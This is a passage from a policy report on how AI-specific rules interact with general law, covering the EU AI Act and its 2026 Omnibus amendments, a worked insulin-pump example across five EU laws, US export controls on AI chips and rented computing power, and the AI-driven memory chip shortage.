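The analysis raised more concerns about the neutral parts. Articles 9 to 15 require high-risk systems to have, among other things, risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. These requirements are too general for an engineer to build to. They do not specify, for example, how many mistakes an exam-marking tool may make. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, have to turn them into technical standards, and a provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. An unelected committee that industry may dominate therefore helps decide how much error students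 should tolerate. The companies also supply much of the information about risk, and they have a reason to under-report it.

The most visible problem with the standards so far is that they were late. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. By then, the duties that depend on the compute threshold, the least neutral part of the Act, had applied for almost a year. A regulator can apply a numerical threshold, even a crude one, without waiting for a committee to define it. As part of the Omnibus's solution, the Commission will request further standards from the same organisations, this time covering the AI Act and sector laws together.

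The Omnibus also made the Act more specific by adding Annex XIV, which sorts AI systems by technique, with separate codes for expert systems, several kinds of machine learning, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents. The annex looks a lot like the list that negotiators dropped from the 2021 draft, but authorities will use it to record which systems a testing body is competent to assess, since an expert on medical images may well know little about chatbots.

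Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The provider of a system not intended for this breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. The Omnibus leaves prosecutors free to use criminal law, which may already cover the same conduct.

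Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, is more critical of this kind of law, arguing that broad AI statutes can fragment legal protection. He would prefer a few narrow duties, such as documentation and clear accountability, anchored in existing law. The AI Act does some of this for products that the EU already regulated.

### One insulin pump, five laws

Suppose a company with 300 employees makes the second insulin pump, the one with the trained model. The pump connects by radio to the patient's phone, and a hospital clinic monitors the readings.

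The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 applies first. It requires the company to manage the pump's risks, including IT security risks, and to have an independent testing body assess the pump before selling it.

The AI Act then classifies the dosing model as high-risk, because it is a safety component of a product that needs such an assessment. The Omnibus narrowed this category by excluding features that only assist the user, unless their failure would endanger health. A chatbot that explains the pump's menus would therefore probably not be high-risk, but one that recommends a dose before a meal would be.

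For the dosing model, the AI Act adds duties to address AI-specific problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model. A model trained mostly on data from adults, for example, might calculate the wrong dose for a child. If the company bought the model from a supplier, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the supplier will provide. A small manufacturer can cite this requirement when it negotiates with a large AI developer.

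The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets "technology-neutral" cyber security requirements for almost all connected hardware and software. Article 2(2) excludes medical devices such as the pump, because their own regulation already addresses cyber security. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover the patient's phone and home router, as well as any radio module that another company sells for use in many products. Manufacturers of such products must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must also keep each security update available for at least ten years.

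The exclusion also means that the pump's manufacturer cannot rely on Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, under which complying with that law can count as complying with the cyber security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. A program that ranks job applicants and runs on an employer's own computers, for example, could qualify. If it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's general security requirements, and its official declaration shows the level of protection that the AI Act demands, the manufacturer does not have to prove its cyber security a second time, but still has to show that the program is accurate and robust.

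The NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers organisations instead of products. It requires the hospital to manage security risks across its networks, including risks from its suppliers, and it also applies to medical device manufacturers above a certain size, such as this one. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not at fault, and a lack of security updates can count as a defect.

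Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in the radio module to falsify the readings, so the model sets too high a dose and the patient ends up in hospital. Once all five laws fully apply, the incident would have these consequences.

| Law | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulation | Pump manufacturer | Reports the injury to the medical device authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Module manufacturer | Sends a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
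| NIS2 Directive | Hospital or pump manufacturer, if the attack seriously disrupts its services | Sends a warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours |
| AI Act | Pump manufacturer | Reports only a breach of fundamental rights law, since the device report covers the injury |
| Product Liability Directive | Patient | Can claim compensation without proving fault |

These reports overlap less than they seem to. The device authority needs to know whether other patients are at risk, while the cyber security teams need to warn everyone whose products contain the same module, including makers of door locks and baby monitors.

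The company repeats more work before the sale, when it has to assess the pump's risks under both the device rules and the AI Act. The AI Act allows it to combine these assessments, and Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the ordinary device assessment. The Omnibus added a stronger remedy in Article 2(13), under which the Commission can limit an AI Act duty if a sector law already gives equal or better protection on the same matter. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

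The Omnibus went further for machinery. It removed machines from most of the AI Act and obliged the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Factory robots will then be subject to AI-specific requirements in a general law, much as Herbosch recommends. Medical devices stayed under the AI Act.

The pump also shows how much the AI-specific rule depends on the general ones. The AI Act requires the dosing model to resist attack, but it puts no duty on the makers of the phone, router or radio module. Without the Cyber Resilience Act, the pump manufacturer would be responsible for a system whose entry points other companies control. The general rules depend less on the AI Act. Without it, device law would still require the pump to dose safely, though with less detailed requirements on training data and bias.

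### The timetable in December 2026

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses that the AI Act lists, such as hiring, and by a year for AI in products such as the pump. The table shows how those duties fit with the general laws.

| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | NIS2 Directive | Security and reporting duties for organisations, through national law |
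| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | New liability rules for products sold from then on |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk duties for listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
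| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | All remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

On the original dates, the company selling the hiring program would have had to meet the AI Act's cyber security requirements 16 months before the Cyber Resilience Act fully applied. As a side effect, the delay cut that gap to nine days, so the company can prepare for both laws at once.

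A patient who buys the pump in January 2027 will have the new right to compensation under the general liability rules, but the company will not have to meet the AI Act's requirements on training data until August 2028. The liability rules also help with the problem that nobody can fully explain the model. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the injury, a court can presume either one if the patient shows that it is likely. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, leaving compensation to the general law.

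Even after August 2028, some pumps will be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design. This spares manufacturers from recertifying old products, but also gives them a reason to launch early and delay redesigns.

The Cyber Resilience Act kept its schedule while the AI Act was delayed, so these dates don't suggest that the EU slowed its general security laws to make room for AI. General laws can also be delayed, though less visibly. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for NIS2, and in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27.

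Competition for staff is a more likely form of displacement. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, government and industry are short of cyber security skills, and the same testing bodies may assess products under both Acts. Demand for their specialists will rise sharply in December 2027, when the two sets of duties begin within days of each other.

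## US export controls on AI chips and on rented computing power

The EU's compute threshold determines which developers have extra duties. Since October 2022 the United States has used similar numerical thresholds to decide which chips companies may sell to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports with both civilian and military uses, runs these controls. Its regulations are mostly technology-general and cover goods as different as capacitors, solar cells for satellites and fingerprint computers. The AI-specific part centers on a short entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090.

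### How the formula picks out an AI chip

Graphics cards and the chips that train language models both spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. The Bureau therefore gives every chip a score for "total processing performance", or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

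MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip makers by convention count this as two operations, which is the reason for the 2 in the formula. The speed on a data sheet usually includes this doubling already, so an exporter can just multiply it by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

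A data-centre chip needs a licence for export to China if it scores 4,800 or more. It reaches that score with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is just above the threshold. Nvidia's data sheet lists its speed as 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. The data sheet also lists 624 trillion for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the Bureau counts only the ordinary speed.

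Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting the chip's speed on a different kind of arithmetic. On 8-bit numbers the A100 is twice as fast, so its score is again 4,992. On the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations need, it performs only 19.5 trillion operations a second, for a score of 1,248. The exporter has to use the highest score. Neural networks tolerate imprecise numbers, so chips built for them do short multiplications very quickly and score highly, which is the only way the formula identifies AI chips.

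Gaming cards do the same short multiplications. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, performs about 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 5,285, higher than the A100's.

The Bureau dealt with this by also considering what a chip is designed and marketed for. The entry does not cover a chip that scores below 4,800 if the manufacturer neither designs nor markets it for data centres. Above that score, the exporter can notify the Bureau of the sale before the first shipment to China, and several agencies then have 25 days to object. If none does, the exporter can ship the chips, though never to a military user. Exporting a gaming card above the threshold therefore involves paperwork and a delay, whereas an application to export an A100 under the 2023 rule was almost certain to be refused.

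The rule combines a measurement of the chip with older, general categories of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that an internet router would not be covered even if it reached the technical limits, because the controls were not meant for telecommunications equipment.

### Chips designed to fall below the line

The 2022 rule's second test measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the speed of the A100's links. The A100 also scores only 4 per cent above the 4,800 threshold, so the Bureau apparently wrote the rule to cover that chip.

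A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a similar version of the faster H100. Both kept almost all of the original chips' calculating speed.

In 2023 the Bureau concluded that chips outside the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. It dropped the data transfer test and added one for "performance density", which is the TPP score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a Chinese company could have bought many small chips and combined them.

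A data-centre chip needs a licence if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92, even if its score is far below 4,800. If a manufacturer cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so each third would have an area of about 275 and a density of about 6.0, and would still need a licence. If the manufacturer cut the design into four, each chip would score 1,248 and would not be covered. The buyer would then have to connect more chips, which costs money and loses some speed.

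The 2023 rule also created a lower tier of data-centre chips that companies could sell to China after notifying the Bureau. It covers chips with a density below 5.92 if they score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The table applies these limits to five Nvidia chips.

| | TPP score | Density | Position under the 2023 rule |
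|---|---|---|---|
| A100, for data centres | 4,992 | 6.0 | Licence for China, normally refused |
| H200, for data centres | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence for China, normally refused |
| H20, for data centres | 2,368 | 2.9 | Free |
| RTX 4090, for games | 5,285 | 8.7 | Notification |
| RTX 4090 D, for games | 4,707 | 7.7 | Free |

Nvidia made the H20 and the RTX 4090 D for China after the rule came out. The H20 is just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The RTX 4090 D has about 11 per cent fewer processing cores than the original card, which puts it 2 per cent below the limit that applies to it. In 2025 Nvidia did the same with its next gaming card, reducing the Chinese version's AI performance score to about 4,750 while leaving its speed in games nearly unchanged.

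This resembles how seed producers turned to mutagenesis when the EU regulated recombinant DNA. But the 2023 limits did leave buyers with slower chips. An A800 calculates as fast as an A100, whereas an H20 has only 15 per cent of the H200's score. The H20's main attraction is its large, fast memory, which a formula that counts only calculations does not measure. This memory is more useful for running a finished model than for training one.

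### Reversals from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's military modernisation, including its policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces, to justify the first controls. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China. The Bureau agreed that some weapons do, but replied that designing hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons requires advanced chips.

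For two years the controls mainly grew. The 2023 rule extended them to more countries and to companies with a Chinese parent company, wherever they operate. In December 2024, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau added more chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

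Two further rules followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The first covered factories that make chips for other companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips, had recently discovered that one of its products was inside an AI processor sold by Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out the checks that manufacturers and packaging companies should make. They now have to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip, unless its designer is approved or they have other evidence that it is not.

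The second was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips almost worldwide, with terms that varied by group of countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

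Policy on sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales of the chip. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 as well.

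Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains the rule that followed on 15 January 2026. The Bureau now considers applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. In nine months the administration went from blocking a chip with a score of 2,368 to considering sales of one with almost seven times that score.

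The conditions require an independent laboratory to test every shipment. The total TPP of chips sent to China also can't exceed half that of chips shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. For example, if American customers receive a million H200s, Chinese customers can receive up to 500,000.

That condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, a proposal in Congress that would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. In 2025 the Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. In early December 2026 Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for that year's defence bill.

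The administration also tightened some controls in 2026. In May it reminded exporters that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needs a licence, even though the Diffusion Rule was not in use. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces that requirement to November 2023. The rule on rented computing power came in November 2026 and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule.

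### What the controls have achieved

The controls have made advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to get. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The success of V3, which drew worldwide attention a few weeks after its release in December 2024, is therefore partly evidence of a gap in that rule, and the Bureau had closed the gap by the time V3 came out. The shortage may also have given the company a reason to train efficiently.

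Smuggling is harder to measure. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. This range is wide enough to support very different views of how well the controls work.

Recent news suggests that the amounts are large. The Information reported more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China alongside its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal, which involves Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The sales figure by itself does not show how many of the chips went to China illegally, since Nvidia could lawfully sell some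 products there.

Stopping smugglers is ordinary customs work. Exporters have to put the chip's classification on the commercial invoice so that everyone who handles the shipment can see what it is, and officials have to visit buyers to check that the servers are still there. Grunewald and Fist point out that the Bureau had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer was also responsible for machine tools, chemicals and every other controlled good, so looking for AI servers left less time for those. The AI-specific rule can't work without this general inspection service and adds to its workload.

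The controls may also have encouraged China to make its own chips. In 2023 one commenter told the Bureau that the controls had already significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of chip-making materials. The Bureau accepted that Chinese companies might fill gaps in the market, and said it had aimed the controls at "key gateway items" that China could not make. China's main state fund for semiconductors raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in May 2024. The last increase was the largest, but the fund began eight years before the first AI chip rule, and the amount it raised had already grown by almost half by 2019. China already wanted its own chip industry, and the controls probably made it spend more and sooner. They also gave Chinese manufacturers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

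### Customer checks at cloud providers

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stay in the data centre, and the customer receives only the results. A company in Shanghai that could not buy an A100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia instead of smuggling them into China.

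The US government had separately been trying to regulate the rental of computing power because foreign hackers often rent American servers. They do so because traffic from a server in Virginia looks less suspicious to an American company than traffic from abroad. They open accounts under false names or through resellers, and have usually stopped using the server by the time investigators get to it. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. This measure was technology-general, since it did not depend on what the customer ran on the server.

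The order gave the department 180 days. By September 2021 the department had only asked the public for preliminary comments, and little happened for the next two years.

President Biden's executive order on AI revived the project in October 2023. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule making cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department met the deadline almost exactly, with a proposed rule dated 29 January 2024 that combined the earlier project with the new reporting requirement. Cloud providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and to report certain AI training runs.

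The department had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still have issued a final rule requiring only the identity checks, but it appears not to have done so.

This sequence fits carry-over better than displacement. The identity checks were two and a half years late when attention to AI brought them a deadline and political support. That support ended with the AI order, and the general measure stalled again. AI may not be the main reason it stalled, because cloud companies had objected from the start to the cost and to handing over customer data.

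Customer checks reappeared in January 2026 as a condition for selling chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's new policy, an exporter has to show that the Chinese buyer will screen its own remote users. The exporter also has to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These requirements apply only when a company seeks a licence to export chips.

### The November 2026 rule

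The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau will decide applications case by case.

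"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by the scores of individual chips gives

12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,400 A100s

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H200s

Each of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s has about the same score as an H200, so their combined score is about 32 million, well over twice the limit.

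At the new limit of 12 million TPP, a developer would need about 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. This assumes 16-bit training, for which the limit equals 750,000 trillion operations per second, and that the developer gets 40 per cent of that speed, which is typical for a large training run. A model with a tenth of the compute would take 39 days. Developers could therefore train modest models within the limit, but training anything near the frontier would be slow.

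A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from several data centres. The rule therefore adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and work as a single whole. A customer might still be able to rent 10 million TPP from each of five unconnected companies. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but would matter less for a company answering millions of separate questions from users.

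The requirement also applies after the original sale. A data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later provides more than the limit to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau also makes claims about the legality of earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls these claims contestable, which is understandable because the Bureau had said in its own opinions for 17 years that renting out computing power was not an export.

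Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports them.

The new limit looks odd next to the January policy. The government is willing to consider allowing sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s to buyers in China, yet it requires a licence before a Chinese company can rent 800 of them in Singapore. Both policies, however, give officials a chance to look at the customer. Until November, a Chinese company could avoid that scrutiny by renting abroad instead of buying openly.

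The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes an unusual line stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. AI chips had probably become too important for the White House to leave to the bureau, which normally handles them.

### Whether the cyber security purpose survived

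The November rule and the 2024 proposal both make companies find out who is renting their computers, but they have little else in common.

| | Proposal of January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | US cloud providers | Chip exporters, foreign data centres and chip factories |
| Which customers | All foreign customers | Companies tied to China, Macau or other embargoed countries |
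| What they check | The account holder's real identity | Who owns the company and how much computing power it uses |
| Smallest case | A single account | More than 12 million TPP |
| Outcome | No final rule | In force since 19 November 2026 |

Suppose a hacker uses a stolen credit card to rent a small server in Virginia, with no AI chip, and sends infected emails to a water utility. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to verify the hacker's identity, which might have deterred the attack or given investigators a lead. The November rule does not require this check. But if a well-known Chinese company openly rents 5,000 H200s in Malaysia, its data centre now needs a licence, even though the company would pass any identity check.

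The Bureau still gives cyber security as a reason, listing "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption" among the things that advanced AI could support, along with better weapons and disinformation. The cyber concern is real now that models can find serious software flaws. But the 2021 order aimed to catch people who attack from rented servers, which is as much a problem now as it was then, and the purpose has since changed to limiting who can develop or run a powerful model.

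The AI rule would also be easier to enforce if the general one existed. A Chinese company can hide its identity by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, which sets up another in Brazil, which rents the chips. Data centres have to trace this ownership themselves. Banks have done similar work for decades under anti-money-laundering law, with registers, trained staff and a shared understanding of what counts as an adequate check. A general duty to identify cloud customers could have begun to build similar resources for computing, at least among American providers.

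### The case for controlling compute

Supporters of chip controls argue that compute is easier to control than the other things AI needs, not that chips are dangerous in themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives four reasons for this.

Large amounts of compute are detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Compute is excludable, since a government can keep a chip from someone, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can pass it on. It is also quantifiable, for example with the TPP formula. The supply is concentrated, since Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A handful of governments can therefore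 affect the world's supply.

The last four years support the argument about supply. When the Bureau changed a numerical threshold, Nvidia redesigned its products within months. Detection has been less successful. A data centre is hard to hide, but a chip fits in a suitcase, and a satellite image of a building in Malaysia does not show who is using the computers inside. Barring people from buying chips was also of limited use while they could still rent computing power.

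The 4,800 threshold answers the simplest version of Mueller's objection, that governments cannot control compute for AI without controlling computing in general. A phone processor that performs 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 280, and ordinary laptops and office servers also score far below the threshold. Sastry and colleagues themselves recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone. Outside AI, the controls probably had the most direct effect on people in China who wanted the best gaming graphics card.

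But the history of the controls supports Mueller's warning that they would spread. They first applied to finished chips. To stop people getting around them, the Bureau added limits on performance density, then extended the controls to memory, to the customers of chip factories, and finally to the customers of data centres. Each addition had a sensible reason but covered more companies whose main business is not AI. For a few months in early 2025, the official plan was to require licences to export AI chips to most of the world.

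The November rule goes further by including an exemption based on what customers do with the chips. Data centres do not need a licence to run "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests videos or products, because the Bureau does not think these systems pose the same threat. This benefits online retailers and social media companies. However, the same chips can also train language models, and their TPP score does not depend on their use. To know whether the exemption applies, a data centre needs to know roughly what its customers are running, but most cloud providers promise not to monitor customers' workloads.

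## AI demand and the supply of memory and older chips

US export controls cover the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used with AI processors, but no AI rule mentions the ordinary memory in a laptop, a router or an infusion pump. The same three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of both kinds. When they make more HBM, they have less factory capacity for other buyers, most of whom have faced a shortage since late 2025. The shortage raises the question of whether governments neglected cheap, older chips while arguing about advanced ones.

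### Three wafers for one

Working memory, or DRAM, holds the data that a processor is currently using. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires so that data reaches the processor faster. A wafer, the round slice of silicon on which chips are made, yields far fewer usable bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM, partly because the wires take up space and one faulty chip can ruin a whole stack.

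Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) says that a bit of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three times as much wafer as a bit of DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers, and that this ratio rises with each generation of HBM. By June 2026 the ratio was more than three to one, according to S&P Global's (2026) summary of Micron's remarks.

Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a month, all for DDR5, and each wafer yields one unit of memory. If the factory moves ten wafers to HBM, its total output is

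90 × 1 + 10 × 1/3 ≈ 93.3

Total supply falls by 6.7 per cent and the supply of ordinary memory by 10 per cent. If the ratio were four to one, the total would be 92.5.

An Nvidia processor could contain 384 gigabytes of HBM by 2027, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* by the Washington think tank CSIS. At the three-to-one ratio, the wafers used for that HBM could instead produce 1,152 gigabytes of ordinary DDR5 memory, enough for 72 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

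AI servers need a lot of ordinary memory and storage as well as HBM, which adds to the pressure on supply. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will take 50 to 70 per cent of the memory chips produced this year. Memory manufacturers had also cut investment after heavy losses in 2023, so few new factories were ready when demand rose.

In December 2025 Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by about 20 per cent in 2026. In the third quarter, shipments were only about 4 per cent higher than a year earlier, while revenue was 369 per cent higher, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04), though part of that increase may come from a shift towards more expensive products.

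### Prices and forecasts

Buyers with supply contracts paid $8.70 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in October 2025 and $48 by September 2026. These figures come from an earnings call at Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, as Herbst reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026). A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight such chips, so their cost per laptop rose from about $70 to $384.

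Early forecasts of memory price rises were far too low. In November 2025 the research firm Counterpoint expected memory modules to cost 50 per cent more by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025). TrendForce, another research firm, soon expected a rise of 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Supply Chain Connect's *Memory Chip Shortage Drives Up Electronics Prices*. TrendForce forecast a rise of only 10 to 15 per cent for the last quarter of 2026, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026).

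DRAM supply can remain short even when prices rise more slowly. Industry sources in Han's *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026) expected the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. That would be a much sharper change than any in the shipment figures so far.

The largest AI and cloud companies have mostly obtained memory by paying more and ordering years ahead. Micron has already committed more than 75 per cent of its 2027 output. But some cloud providers and server makers have had to replace 96- or 128-gigabyte memory modules with 32- or 64-gigabyte ones, according to Swain.

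Smaller buyers have had more trouble. Team Group's chief executive said the company could not get enough memory under its contracts and had to pay 30 to 50 per cent more on the open market. Apple raised the starting prices of its iPhone 18 Pro models by $100 and reportedly cut component orders. Herbst adds that the research firm IDC expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by 16.7 per cent in 2026.

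Predictions of when the shortage will end differ by years. The analyst's forecast in the table comes from *AI chip shortage threatens medical device supply* in Becker's Hospital Review.

| Who | Reported | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights, a research firm | August 2026 | Could last two more years |
| Micron | October 2026 | 2027 and 2028 tighter than 2026, with no end in sight |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | Lasts until 2030 |
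| Team Group | November 2026 | Ends in the second half of 2028 at the earliest |

Three of these forecasters sell memory and benefit when worried customers sign long contracts. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor, expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028 and points out that earlier memory booms ended when new supply arrived.

According to Total Telecom's *Telecom associations warn of US memory chip shortage* (2026), associations of telecoms, medical device, car and retail companies wrote to the US Treasury and Commerce secretaries on 3 June 2026, asking the government to expand supply and ensure that consumer-facing companies got a share of existing output. The three manufacturers replied that intervention could distort the market. Micron, the only American company among them, makes less than 2 per cent of its memory in the United States, according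 to CSIS, so the government has little domestic production to redirect.

### Firewalls, medical devices and old computers

A memory shortage can weaken security if it keeps old equipment in use. A hospital that cannot buy a new firewall, for example, may keep one that no longer receives patches.

Network equipment now takes longer to arrive. Companies used to wait 30 to 45 days for various kinds of IT infrastructure and now wait six, 12 or even 18 months, according to an analyst in Desmond's *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here’s how to cope* (2026). Switches use less memory than servers, but their prices and waiting times have also risen sharply. Zyxel, a Taiwanese maker of network equipment, has reported both problems, according to Jing's *AI squeezes chip component capacity as Zyxel flags longer lead times* (2026).

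The research firm Dell'Oro expects revenue from firewalls and similar hardware to grow by 7 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030, according to *AI, refresh cycles put new life into network security hardware* (Davison, 2026). Customers could still receive fewer devices, because revenue also depends on prices. If prices rise by 19 per cent and unit sales fall by 10 per cent, revenue grows by about 7 per cent.

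Medical device makers use only 1 to 2 per cent of the world's memory, but they often have to test a replacement chip and document the change before using it, and sometimes need a regulator's approval. In a survey for AdvaMed's *Memory chip shortages* (2026), 75 per cent of responding companies reported memory constraints and 63 per cent reported rationing by suppliers or limited availability. AdvaMed is a trade association that wants priority for its members, and it does not report how many companies responded or how many devices were delayed.

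The evidence on old computers is mixed. Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many older PCs lack the hardware that Windows 11 requires, so their owners have to buy new ones to upgrade. In July 2026 Windows 10 still ran on 16.9 per cent of Windows PCs. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reports that the average Windows 10 device had about three times as many known flaws as a Windows 11 device, and that migration was slowing. Analysts in a Russian trade article, *Цены на процессоры и память задерживают переход на Windows 11* (Открытые системы, 2026), blame processor and memory prices for the delay and expect no change before 2028 or 2029.

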